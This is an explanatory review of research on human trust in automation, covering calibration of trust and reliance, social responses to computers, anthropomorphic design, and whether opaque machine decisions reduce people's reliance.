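# Human trust in autonomous machines, and how unclear machine decisions affect reliance

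## What does it mean to trust a machine?

Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, study trust in automation to learn why people hand a task to a machine or keep it for themselves, and whether they choose well. The choice has become harder as machines work for longer without instruction and reach decisions in ways that the person in charge cannot follow. A common claim is that clearer machines would help, because people trust a clear machine more than an unclear one and use it better. Testing that claim requires separating several meanings of the everyday word "trust", including a feeling about the machine, a plan to use it and the act of using it.

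### Automation, autonomy and trust

Much of the field takes its definitions from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review by two engineers at the University of Iowa. It defines automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Autopilots and spam filters both qualify. An autonomous system is automation that chooses and carries out actions for some time without step-by-step human direction. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) names self-governance as the main difference between automation and autonomous systems. Self-governance comes in degrees. A car that picks its own route and steers along it has a good deal more than cruise control that holds a set speed, which has very little.

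Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter, because someone who can check every answer without effort, or who has nothing to lose if an answer is wrong, doesn't need trust.

Reliance is the behaviour of letting a machine act or following its advice. Some researchers who study alarms divide this behaviour into "compliance", when a person acts on an alarm, and "reliance" in a narrower sense, when a person takes silence to mean that all is well.

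### From belief to behaviour

Earlier writers disagreed about what trust is. Some defined it as an expectation, others as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and a few as the risky act itself. Lee and See resolve this disagreement with a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour.

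One of the laboratory tasks in their review illustrates the chain from belief to action. The participant operates a simulated pasteurisation plant and can either run a pump by hand or give it to an automatic controller. After watching the controller, the participant comes to believe that it is accurate. That belief, along with a good deal of feeling, produces an attitude of trust. The trust contributes to an intention to hand over the pump, which the participant may or may not act on.

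Factors other than trust also affect whether people rely on a machine. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still prefer manual control because they are confident in their own ability, because switching is more trouble than it saves, or because they want to find out how the plant responds. An operator who intends to switch may not have time, or may set the controller up incorrectly. Conversely, an overloaded operator may rely on a machine they do not much trust. Lee and See conclude that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

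*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collected studies that measured both how much people said they trusted a machine and how much they relied on it. The average correlation between the two, weighted by the number of participants, was 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Differences in trust therefore accounted for about 2% of the differences in reliance. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest came from a group of only six people, so the average is a better guide than the extremes.

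The low figure describes differences between people and does not mean that trust and reliance are unrelated. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also looked at experiments in which researchers changed the machine's reliability. Higher reliability raised both trust ratings and reliance, but the ratings rose twice as fast. Lee and See cite an equation that modeled operators' reliance over time and accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in their patterns of reliance, though part of this was due to inertia. A designer who makes a machine more reliable can thus expect both trust and reliance to rise, but differences in trust between operators are a poor guide to which of them will use the machine more.

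Recent work shows a sharper difference between trust and reliance. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were openly sceptical of AI systems, complaining of invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on them heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, partly because of the social barriers to asking. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found that self-reported trust did not predict use of the automation among seventeen Army aviators.

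### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the grounds for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including its record so far, its reliability and its ability at the current task. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve what the user wants. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the current use falls within what they intended.

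The headings correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence, the usual terms in research on trust between people. Purpose and benevolence match least well, because a machine has no intentions of its own. Trust in a machine's purpose is trust in its designers' intentions, as far as the user knows them.

People also use one ground for trust to infer another. An operator who has seen a controller handle many disturbances will guess at how it works, and one who knows how it works can estimate how it will perform in new conditions. Trust tends to be more stable when it rests on several grounds than when it rests on one.

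Opacity, the user's inability to see or understand how a machine reached its decision, removes process as a basis for trust. The user still has the machine's record and its stated purpose, and either can support strong trust. In an experiment by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for had a high level of trust in its purpose before they had seen any record of its performance. So the theory does not imply that opacity must lower trust. Opacity is more likely to make it harder for the user to predict where the machine will fail next, because a record covers past cases and a statement of purpose covers the cases the designers had in mind.

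Trust depends a great deal on predictability. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large fault that always produced the same error. People can work around a systematic fault once they learn its pattern, and they keep relying on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

People can come to trust a machine without carefully weighing the evidence about it. Lee and See describe two routes to trust that take less effort than careful analysis. In one, people judge by category and reputation, as when they trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and rules behind the title. In the other, they respond emotionally, above all when a machine confirms or violates an expectation. According to Lee and See, this emotional response has the most influence on what people do.

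### The loop between trust and use

Reliance in turn affects trust, because people learn about many machines mainly by using them. A person can watch how well a system highlights possible targets on a screen without acting on what it highlights, but an operator can see how well a pump controller works only while it is running the pump. An operator who distrusts the controller and switches to manual gets no further evidence about it, so the distrust persists. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust did not fully recover in experiments where a faulty controller later improved.

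The same loop can lead two similar people to different levels of trust. An operator who starts with slightly more trust uses the automation, sees it work and trusts it more, while one who starts with slightly less stays on manual control and never learns that the automation works. Early experience therefore has a disproportionate effect on trust. So does the machine's worst behaviour, which tends to determine how much people trust it. After a fault, trust drops most at first, keeps falling for a while and takes time to recover.

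People check a machine less when they trust it more, so they see less evidence of whether their trust is justified and are less likely to notice when the machine goes wrong. In the studies that tracked eye movements, Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, about twice the size of the correlation between trust and reliance.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard names for problems in how people rely on automation come from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped.

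Lee and See give cases of people relying on automation too much and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The pilots of an Airbus A320 left the autopilot in control while it flew the aircraft into a crash. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the benefit of automation.

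Parasuraman and Riley trace much of the disuse of automation to false alarms, which are common mainly because the dangers are rare. When a danger is rare, even an accurate alarm has far more chances to sound falsely than correctly. If designers set its sensitivity without accounting for this, most of its warnings will be false, and people will learn to ignore them.

That example already shifts some of the responsibility away from the operator. Parasuraman and Riley use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Engineers automate whatever they can, and the operator's job is whatever is left over. Abuse encourages both misuse and disuse. Someone whose only duty is to watch a machine that almost never fails will probably stop watching closely, and it would be odd to blame that on the person's character.

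### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Relying on a machine too much and relying on it too little are both failures, so trust should be judged by how well it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call this match calibration. They call trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them distrust, which can lead to disuse.

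Calibration alone is a coarse measure, so they add two refinements. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. A person with poor resolution trusts a machine that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a driver might trust a car to keep its lane but not to handle junctions. With high temporal specificity, the driver's trust would drop when fog came down and recover when it lifted.

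People can do at least some of this. In the process-control experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Keeping up with changes over time looks harder, because trust adjusts slowly after a fault.

### Measuring trust and reliance

Kohn and colleagues found thirty ways researchers have measured trust in automation. The best-known questionnaire, the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, has twelve items, some about reliability and integrity and others about deception and harm. But researchers more often write their own scale, and many of these are a single question about how much the person trusts the system. Behavioural measures record whether people follow the machine's advice, hand it tasks they could do themselves, override it or check its work. Fewer studies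 use bodily signals such as heart rate and gaze.

Each approach has a weakness. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) reports that many questionnaires mix items about trust as an attitude with items about what the person intends to do. It also points out that people can make the same decision to rely on a machine whether or not they think it is trustworthy. Given Patton's correlation of 0.15, a researcher who records reliance and reports it as trust may well be wrong about both.

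Researchers also have to decide what counts as a good trust score. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 938 people about police facial recognition and biometric payment with a nine-item questionnaire. They argue that healthy trust lies in the moderate-to-high range, and that the answer "I trust it completely" may be a sign of overtrust. The warning is sensible, but they assumed the range rather than deriving it from the data. Their respondents had watched a short video about each system, and nobody compared the ratings with how well the system worked. Without that comparison, a questionnaire cannot show whether trust is calibrated.

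Appropriate reliance means relying on the machine when it is right or better than oneself, and not otherwise. To detect it, researchers have to know who was right in each case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to do this. In 20 of them, participants first answered alone, then saw the machine's advice and could change their answer. The most informative cases are whether participants switch when they were wrong and the advice is right, and whether they keep their answer when they were right and the advice is wrong. Counting how often people agree with the machine doesn't show this, because the count includes cases in which they had already reached the same answer.

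In 20 of the 22 experiments the participants were novices, many doing tasks outside their expertise, and seven experiments used a simulated AI system. So the results may not carry over to a pilot or a radiographer with years of practice on one machine.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how far appropriate reliance can differ from high trust. A person must judge 100 cases with the help of an automated aid. The aid is right 90% of the time in the 80 ordinary cases and 50% of the time in the 20 unusual ones. Working alone, the person is right 75% of the time in both kinds of case. The table gives the expected number of correct answers for four ways of using the aid.

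| When the person follows the aid | Correct in 80 ordinary cases | Correct in 20 unusual cases | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Never | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Only in ordinary cases | 72 | 15 | 87 |
| Only in unusual cases | 60 | 10 | 70 |

A campaign to increase trust might move this person from never following the aid to always following it, which would produce seven more correct answers. More trust could not improve the result further, because the person would already be following the aid every time. To get the five correct answers still missing, the person would have to rely on the aid less, and in the right cases.

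How often a person follows the aid is, by itself, a poor guide to how many cases they get right. The person who follows it only in ordinary cases does so 80 times and gets 87 cases right overall. Someone who followed it in 80 cases chosen at random could expect to get about 81 right. Following it only in the unusual cases gives 70, which is worse than having no aid.

Calibrating trust to the machine's average accuracy is not enough either. Suppose the person learns, correctly, that the aid is right 82% of the time overall. Since 82% is higher than 75%, they would naturally conclude that they should follow it every time. Their trust matches the machine's overall capability perfectly but lacks temporal specificity, so the five answers are still lost.

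Real teams often do worse than the first row. Patton notes that people frequently reject correct advice, which makes the human-machine pair less accurate than the automation alone. Lee and See cite other experiments in which the pair did better than either alone. They therefore tell designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

The person in the third row, who gets 87 cases right, could still do better. They sort cases by kind, but accept the aid's eight errors among the ordinary ones. Someone who spotted every error the aid made and used their own judgement instead would get about 95 right, provided that the person and the aid do not tend to fail on the same cases. Nobody should expect to reach 95, but to get closer, the person needs some sign in the individual case that the aid is wrong, and an opaque aid's reasoning cannot provide one.

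## Why do people respond to machines socially?

People who cannot follow a machine's reasoning still form an impression of the machine, partly from its name, voice and manners. In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University found that people applied some social rules to desktop computers, even though they knew that computers have no feelings. Many designers have since assumed that people will trust a machine more if it has human manners. The evidence for that assumption is mixed, and the original finding is now in doubt too.

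### The social-actors experiments

The Stanford group called its approach "computers are social actors", often shortened to CASA. The researchers took a finding about how people treat one another, replaced one of the people with a computer and checked whether the finding still held. Nass (1992) reported in an early talk, *Computers Are Social Actors*, that experienced computer users considered praise of others more valid than self-praise when they judged computers, as people do when they judge one another.

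The group's best-known experiment, from 1994, tested politeness. People rate an interviewer more kindly when that interviewer asks for the rating than when somebody else does. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes how the Stanford group looked for the same habit towards a computer. Thirty students each completed a tutorial on a desktop computer, which presented 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. The computer then ran a 12-question test, marked eight answers as correct whatever the student had chosen, and displayed praise for its own teaching. Afterwards, the students rated the sessions on adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly". Ten typed their ratings into the same computer, ten used an identical computer in the next room, and ten used pencil and paper.

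Students who rated the computer on that same machine gave it an average score of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who rated it on a different one. Their ratings also varied less from student to student, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. The program had no voice or face and never used the word "I", so its design gave students very little reason to respond to it socially.

In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) asked whether social habits affect how far people follow a computer's advice. They had 56 students rank 12 objects, including a flashlight, a mirror and a quart of water, by their value for survival in a desert. Each student then exchanged views on every object with a computer and ranked the objects again. The computer's ranking looked independent, but the program derived it from the student's own, so an object the student had ranked second might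 appear fifth. Every student therefore faced the same amount of disagreement and read the same text.

The researchers varied two things that turn people into a team. They told half the students that they belonged to a "blue team" with a "blue computer", and the others that they were individuals working with a "green computer". Independently of the label, they told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that only their own work would count. The team label had no measurable effect, but students who expected a shared evaluation felt more like part of a team, thought the computer's information was better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's.

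That second result fits the theory poorly, because labels can influence how people respond to each other. Nass and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which badges and a team name on the door were enough to make messages from supposed teammates more persuasive. They suggest that a label may work only when it makes people feel dependent on each other. A shared evaluation also gives students a practical reason to take the computer's ranking seriously, though this would not explain why they found identical text friendlier.

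*Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviewed experiments on this behavior, including some in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers, and concluded that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly". Reeves and Nass proposed that the reason is evolutionary. For nearly all of human history, they argued, anything that gave praise or held a conversation was a person, so the brain developed fast, automatic responses to such cues and has had no time to develop different ones for computers. They distinguished these responses from anthropomorphism in the sense of a conscious belief that a thing has human qualities. In their view, a person can sincerely deny that a computer has feelings and still be polite to it, and experience with computers should not change this.

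### A failed replication

Heyselaar tested that last prediction by repeating the politeness experiment with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original scripts and an ordinary desktop computer. The average score was 5.7 on both the same computer and the different one. Answers varied about equally in the two groups.

Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. The students of the early 1990s used computers daily, but mostly for email and word processing, and a computer that taught them and commented on its own teaching was new to them. People have shown similar early enthusiasm for other technologies. Children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage had shrunk after three weeks. In another study, people who chatted with a social chatbot over three weeks found it less likeable and believable with each conversation.

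The novelty account is plausible, but one failed replication cannot establish it. The original experiment had only ten people in each group, so chance may have exaggerated the effect, although Nass and colleagues also mention a later, unpublished politeness result. Heyselaar's classification of other studies is also debatable. Heyselaar counts a text chatbot that produced no social effect in 2003 as familiar technology, but a talking navigation system that did produce one in 2005 as new.

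Heyselaar also suggests that people may now assume all computers share data, and so were polite on both machines. The scores fit this explanation rather well. The score on the same computer stayed where it was, and the score on the different computer rose to match it. If people had stopped being polite, the score on the same computer should have fallen towards 4.5. This is only weak evidence, though, because it compares students in two countries 30 years apart.

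People do not treat robots entirely as they treat other people. *One size fits all?* (2026) adapted a standard test of considerateness between people for use with robots. Participants were less considerate towards robots than people are towards each other, even after the researchers adjusted the setting and materials. The paper also cites experiments with money games in which people cooperated more with humans than with robots.

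Researchers disagree about how people will respond to conversational AI. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) assumes that people will treat language models socially because the models are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer could. If novelty is the whole explanation, that response should fade. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) raises the possibility that people who spend enough time with such systems develop habits specific to machines and stop applying the ones they use with people. Their behaviour would still be social, but findings about trust between people would predict it poorly.

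### Names, voices and faces

Lee and See report that a program's manner affects how readily people accept it. Dominant users tended to like a computer that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this". But people may be polite to a program or like its tone without trusting it with anything important.

In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley tested trust more directly with 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second had a car that could control its own speed and steering, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. A third had the same self-driving car, but it was named Iris and a recorded female voice delivered much the same script. Late in the drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. The researchers designed the crash to be unavoidable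 and clearly the other driver's fault.

The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and by how calm people stayed in the crash, which they judged from heart rate and observers' ratings of how startled people looked. People in the car called Iris were calmer than those in the plain self-driving car, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. They also reported more trust, but the difference was small enough to be chance. After the crash, they blamed the car and the people who made it less.

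Calmness in a crash is an odd measure of trust. It also doesn't measure reliance, because participants couldn't choose whether to let the car continue. Waytz and colleagues attribute the extra trust to a belief that the car had a human-like mind. However, their questions about its mind included how well it could plan a route and anticipate what was about to happen, which is close to asking whether it could drive. People may have just thought that the talking car was more capable. General Motors paid for part of the research, and a carmaker has an interest in both findings, the calmer passengers and the reduced blame.

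The wider evidence is also inconclusive. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) describes a pooled analysis of 25 older studies of machines with human-like faces. Having a face accounted for about 2% of the variation in each of self-reported trust and behaviour. Several later experiments, with drones, bomb-disposal robots and industrial robots, found no effect on behaviour. In one, people complained that an industrial robot's face was distracting, and they trusted the robot less.

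A human-like form can still matter when it makes a signal easier to read. *Humans vs. Robots* (Merwin, Hammack and colleagues, 2026) showed 106 people videos of a hand pointing at one of two boxes. The hand then disappeared for three seconds before a toy emerged from one of the boxes, and an eye tracker recorded where people looked while they waited. They looked towards the indicated box after seeing a human hand or a five-fingered robot hand, but not after seeing a three-pronged gripper, although all three were equally reliable. The gripper had no separate index finger and had to point with its whole body, so people may have ignored it because the gesture was unclear, not because they saw it as a mere machine.

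Participants' stated trust in a hand was not directly related to whether they followed its pointing. Their trust depended mainly on how intelligent and likeable they thought the hand was. *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a Lund University thesis based on video experiments, similarly found that people may judge an agent's trustworthiness more by its performance than by human-like looks or behaviour.

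### When a machine makes mistakes

Human-like features might matter more after a machine has made mistakes. *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which a computer, an avatar or a human gave people advice that gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, and this difference was larger under greater uncertainty. The difference mostly disappeared when the researchers gave the advisers human-like ways of repairing trust.

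Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) tried to replicate this in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, as the share of correct advice fell from 100% to zero. Trust declined differently across the advisers, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them resisted the decline.

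Designers should not necessarily want this resistance. If a fault is brief, a user who keeps trusting the machine avoids needless disuse. If the advice has become permanently worse, as in these experiments, continuing to trust it is overtrust. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (2025) cites research in which customers saw a more human-like chatbot as more honest and were more willing to forgive its failures. This forgiveness may suit a business, but a patient who forgives a medical chatbot too readily may follow its next piece of bad advice.

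The usual explanation for such differences is that people expect human colleagues to make mistakes but expect machines to be nearly perfect. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (2023) summarises research in which high expectations made trust fall more steeply after a machine's error than after a human's. Researchers call one form of this reaction algorithm aversion. People might therefore lose less trust in a machine that seems more human, because they hold it to a lower standard.

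The penalty does not appear in every experiment. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in the simulated pasteurisation plant. Some people believed they were handing the pump to an automatic controller and others believed they were handing it to another operator, but the same program ran it in both cases. When the program's performance declined, trust dropped quickly in both groups. An error probably reduces trust in a machine more than trust in a person only when people began with higher expectations of the machine.

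### No intentions and no reputation to protect

Loyalty and goodwill are central to trust between people. A machine has neither, but Lee and See point out that people may still attribute intentions to it, especially when it speaks. This can lead them to misread its behaviour. A colleague's apology for an error is some evidence that they will try not to repeat it, but a machine's apology is no such evidence unless the machine, or the people who maintain it, will change something as a result.

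When people decide whether to trust each other, each also knows that the other is judging them. In the pasteurisation experiment, people who thought that others saw them as less trustworthy were more likely to hand the pump to a partner they believed was human, but not to one they believed was a machine. Their trust in the partner was more closely related to the decision to hand over control when they believed the partner was a machine. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that people see responsibility as shared with a human partner but feel that it stays with them when they use a machine.

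Brain imaging also suggests that people's responses to machines and humans partly overlap. In a study of repeated cooperation games that Lee and See cite, one brain region linked to cooperation responded to both human and machine partners when they cooperated, while another responded only when the partner was human.

Trust in machines can also develop in a different order than trust in close relationships, where people tend to start with what the other person does, then come to see them as dependable, and only later have faith in their motives. Machine operators may start with faith, as those in Muir and Moray's study did after reading about the automation's purpose. Lee and See do not think this is unique to machines, since strangers on temporary teams also have to trust each other before they have any shared history.

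### Does social response make up for missing understanding?

One argument for taking social responses to machines seriously is that people fall back on them when they cannot understand a machine. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex to understand fully and no procedure covers the situation. Social habits could supply some of that trust. In *Trust in things*, Akiyoshi describes how readily people rely on such habits with one another. When someone who looks like a professor walks up to the podium, students assume that this is their instructor and rarely ask for proof.

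This argument is hard to reconcile with Reeves and Nass's original explanation. If social responses are automatic, they should be just as strong in people who understand a machine well, whereas if they substitute for understanding, they should weaken as people learn. The evidence somewhat favours the second view. De Visser and colleagues found larger effects under greater uncertainty, and Carter and colleagues cite an experiment in which novices trusted robots with human-like head movements more, but only until they better understood what the robots could do. However, the students in the original politeness experiment responded socially despite using computers every day, and many of them wrote their own programs. They did have little experience of computers that behaved socially.

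People also have non-social ways of coping with a lack of understanding. Akiyoshi notes that passengers board trains without knowing how the railway operates, and that people accept vaccines without detailed knowledge of the immune system. Neither requires treating the technology as a person, so people can trust a machine they don't understand even if it lacks human manners.

It matters more whether social cues help people rely on a machine in the right cases. Carter and colleagues asked 98 students to identify ships through a simulated periscope with advice from a system called SAM. The advice was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. SAM appeared as either a humanoid robot or a camera lens. It spoke in a monotone, with human-like intonation that varied at random, or with a rise in pitch that marked the part of its advice that was wrong.

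Students rated both varied voices as more human-like than the monotone, but only the informative one helped them tell good advice from bad. On a scale where zero means accepting bad advice as readily as good, they scored 2.1 with the monotone, 2.2 with the random voice and 4.5 with the informative one. Students also gave higher trust ratings with the informative voice than with the monotone, and were more confident in the advice they accepted. SAM's appearance made no difference to any of these measures, but the evidence on appearance is weaker because students who saw only one version did not rate the robot as more human-like than the lens.

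The informative voice had an unusual advantage because its tone was always right and the students had practised recognising it. Carter and colleagues predict that the same information would help in any form. They did not compare the voice with a simple on-screen warning, so the experiment cannot show whether a human-like delivery helped more than the information alone.

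## Do people rely less on a machine whose decisions they cannot understand?

If people need information from a machine more than they need it to have human manners, an opaque machine puts them at a disadvantage, and they might avoid using it. Researchers in explainable AI, who build tools to show how AI systems reach their outputs, often start from the expectation that people trust an opaque machine less and therefore use it less. Experiments support the claim about trust in some settings. The evidence that people use opaque machines less is weaker, and one of the most careful tests found no effect.

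### From opacity to disuse

In *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, Alarcon and Capiola (2025) trace the difficulty of understanding machine decisions to the complexity of newer models. A decision tree can be simple enough to read, but a deep neural network passes data through many nodes, each of which weights and combines its inputs. Often nobody could follow the calculation, even if they could see every number in it.

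People may not mind being unable to understand a machine's decisions while its answers are right. After an error, however, they cannot tell whether the machine missed one odd case or has a general fault, and they cannot predict which later cases it will also get wrong. They may therefore doubt every later answer.

A single error can change whether a user should rely on a machine. Suppose a sound machine is right 90% of the time, but there is a 10% chance that this machine has a hidden fault and is right only half the time. Before seeing it work, a user should expect it to be right 86% of the time. If its first answer is wrong, the chance of a fault rises to 36%, because a faulty machine errs five times as often as a sound one. Its expected accuracy then falls to 76%. A user who is right 80% of the time without the machine should therefore follow it before the error but not after. If the user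 could see that the error had a harmless cause, such as a smudge on the camera, they would have no reason to stop.

It can be reasonable to reject an opaque machine after one mistake, at least early on. A mistake should matter less as the user gains experience with the machine. If the machine had first given ten right answers, the chance of a hidden fault would be well under one in a thousand, and a single error would barely change it (unless the machine can also break down later). Seeing how the machine reaches its decisions can also lower trust, because a user who sees that an error came from a real fault should abandon the machine at once.

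Lower trust leads to disuse only if the user has a better alternative. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, propose that people compare how reliable they think the machine is with how reliable they think they are. Both estimates can be wrong. People tend to overrate their own ability, which encourages disuse even when they judge the machine correctly.

### Errors with and without a reason

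In several experiments described by Dzindolet and colleagues, students looked at about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and said whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. About half did. Each slide appeared for three-quarters of a second, and a program called a contrast detector also classified it as "present" or "absent".

The students had high expectations of the program at first. The researchers warned them that their aid was not perfect and asked how many errors it would make in the next 200 slides. On average, students who expected to work with the program predicted about 14 errors, while those who expected to see a previous student's answers predicted 46.

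Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with the soldier slides to test how people's trust in an aid changes once they see how it performs. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

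This experiment gives the clearest support for the idea that people underuse machines they cannot understand, because giving the students a reason for the errors was enough to prevent the loss of trust. It gives weaker support for the idea that understanding a machine leads people to use it well. Someone who knows that a program searches for contrasts could discount its verdict on a slide full of deep shadows. But the students seem to have taken the explanation largely as reassurance. If they had mainly used it to decide which verdicts to discount, it should have raised trust in the good aids much more than in the bad ones.

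Other experiments with the same slides suggest that when people don't rely on a machine, the reason often has little to do with how hard its decisions are to understand. Students saw the program's answer only after recording their own. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the program's would count on ten randomly chosen slides, and they earned 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Among students who had learned that the program was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own answers.

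Only 23% of participants explained their choice by saying they trusted the contrast detector less than themselves. Some felt obliged to rely on their own work, and one wrote that coupons earned that way seemed fairer. Dzindolet and colleagues also suspect that relying on oneself gives a feeling of control. Understanding the detector better would not remove these motives, although in a later experiment, feedback showing that it had the better record reduced disuse.

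The timing of the advice also mattered. Students who saw the program's verdict before answering tended towards misuse. They were wrong on 27% of the slides where the program was wrong, and on 13% of those where it was right. These figures do not measure the program's influence exactly, because the students would have missed some of the soldiers without any help. But the students who had refused to stake coupons on the program were using the same sort of program as those who followed its wrong advice, and did not obviously understand it any less.

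### The feeling of understanding

People also turn down machines that they have never seen fail. Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of recommendations*, studied this with jokes, where one would expect friends and relatives to have an advantage over a computer. In one study, described by Valley News (2016), 61 pairs of visitors to a Chicago museum each rated 12 jokes. Each person then saw four of their partner's ratings and predicted the other eight. A recommender system using ratings from 454 people predicted better than the partners did.

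According to a Forbes article quoted in *It's No Joke*, algorithms picked the joke that people found funnier slightly more often than humans did, 61% of the time compared with 57%. The sample was 75 pairs of people, most of whom had known each other for more than five years. Participants were still averse to relying on the algorithms. Yeomans and colleagues attribute part of this aversion to a belief that the way humans make recommendations is easier to understand. Someone who prefers a friend's recommendation gives up about four good picks in a hundred, which is a small loss, and may enjoy the friend's suggestion for other reasons.

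People may be wrong to believe that humans are easier to understand than machines. Bonezzi (2022) points out that judges and recruiters routinely make decisions without explaining how they reached them. Hardly anyone can say what happens in a dermatologist's mind during a skin examination either, though people may feel that they can.

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, tested whether people rely less on a machine whose decisions they cannot understand, in five experiments with 2,699 people. According to a poster of an earlier version (Cadario, 2020), participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how a doctor or an algorithm examines skin scans for cancer. They then tried to write out the steps and rated their understanding again. Trying to explain the method lowered the average rating from 5.08 to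 4.52 for the doctor, but only from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm. People had overestimated their understanding of both, but much more for the doctor. They still felt that they understood the doctor better after trying to explain.

Two more experiments tested whether this difference affects willingness to use the algorithm. Some participants saw a simple explanation of how the doctor or the algorithm reaches a diagnosis. One diagram showed that the algorithm compares a photograph of a mole with a library of moles known to be harmless or cancerous. The table gives the average ratings, again out of 7.

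| | Doctor, no explanation | Doctor, explanation | Algorithm, no explanation | Algorithm, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment: felt understanding | 5.31 | 5.79 | 4.20 | 5.71 |
| One experiment: willingness to use | 5.18 | 5.32 | 4.61 | 5.31 |
| Other experiment: felt understanding | 5.20 | 6.15 | 4.50 | 5.92 |
| Other experiment: willingness to use | 5.73 | 6.07 | 4.66 | 5.49 |

In both experiments, explaining the algorithm made people more willing to use it. In one, the explanation eliminated their preference for the doctor. In the other, people who saw an explanation felt they understood the algorithm almost as well as the doctor but still preferred the doctor by more than half a point, so something besides understanding was holding them back. The design may have slightly exaggerated the benefit, because people who saw an explanation rated their understanding both before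 and after it, which could have hinted at the answer the researchers hoped for.

The team also placed Google advertisements for a skin cancer app. One version said only that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other added that it does this by comparing their shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. Across about 14,000 showings, people clicked on the plain advertisement 3.29% of the time and the one with the explanation 6.36% of the time. The difference is large, and clicks measure behaviour, unlike ratings of willingness. But clicking on an advertisement is very different from following a diagnosis, and people may simply prefer more detailed advertisements.

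A sentence in an advertisement can make people feel that they understand an image classifier, and this feeling was apparently enough to make them more willing to use the app. They felt this without learning what real understanding would require, such as which moles the app gets wrong or how it performs on different skin. Cadario and colleagues had just shown how unreliable the same feeling is when people think they understand doctors' decisions.

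### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

A rival account is that people rely less on a machine after seeing it make errors, whether or not they understand its decisions. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave that name to people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical algorithm. Their participants were especially likely to do this after watching the algorithm perform, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

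Opacity alone cannot easily explain this pattern, because an algorithm is no more opaque after people see it forecast than before, yet they were more averse to it afterwards. Opacity might still make errors more damaging, as in the worked example, where a user can't tell a hidden fault from bad luck. But people had watched the algorithm win, which should have persuaded them that its errors were bad luck. High expectations fit the evidence better, since the students who judged the soldier slides had expected far fewer errors from a program than from a person.

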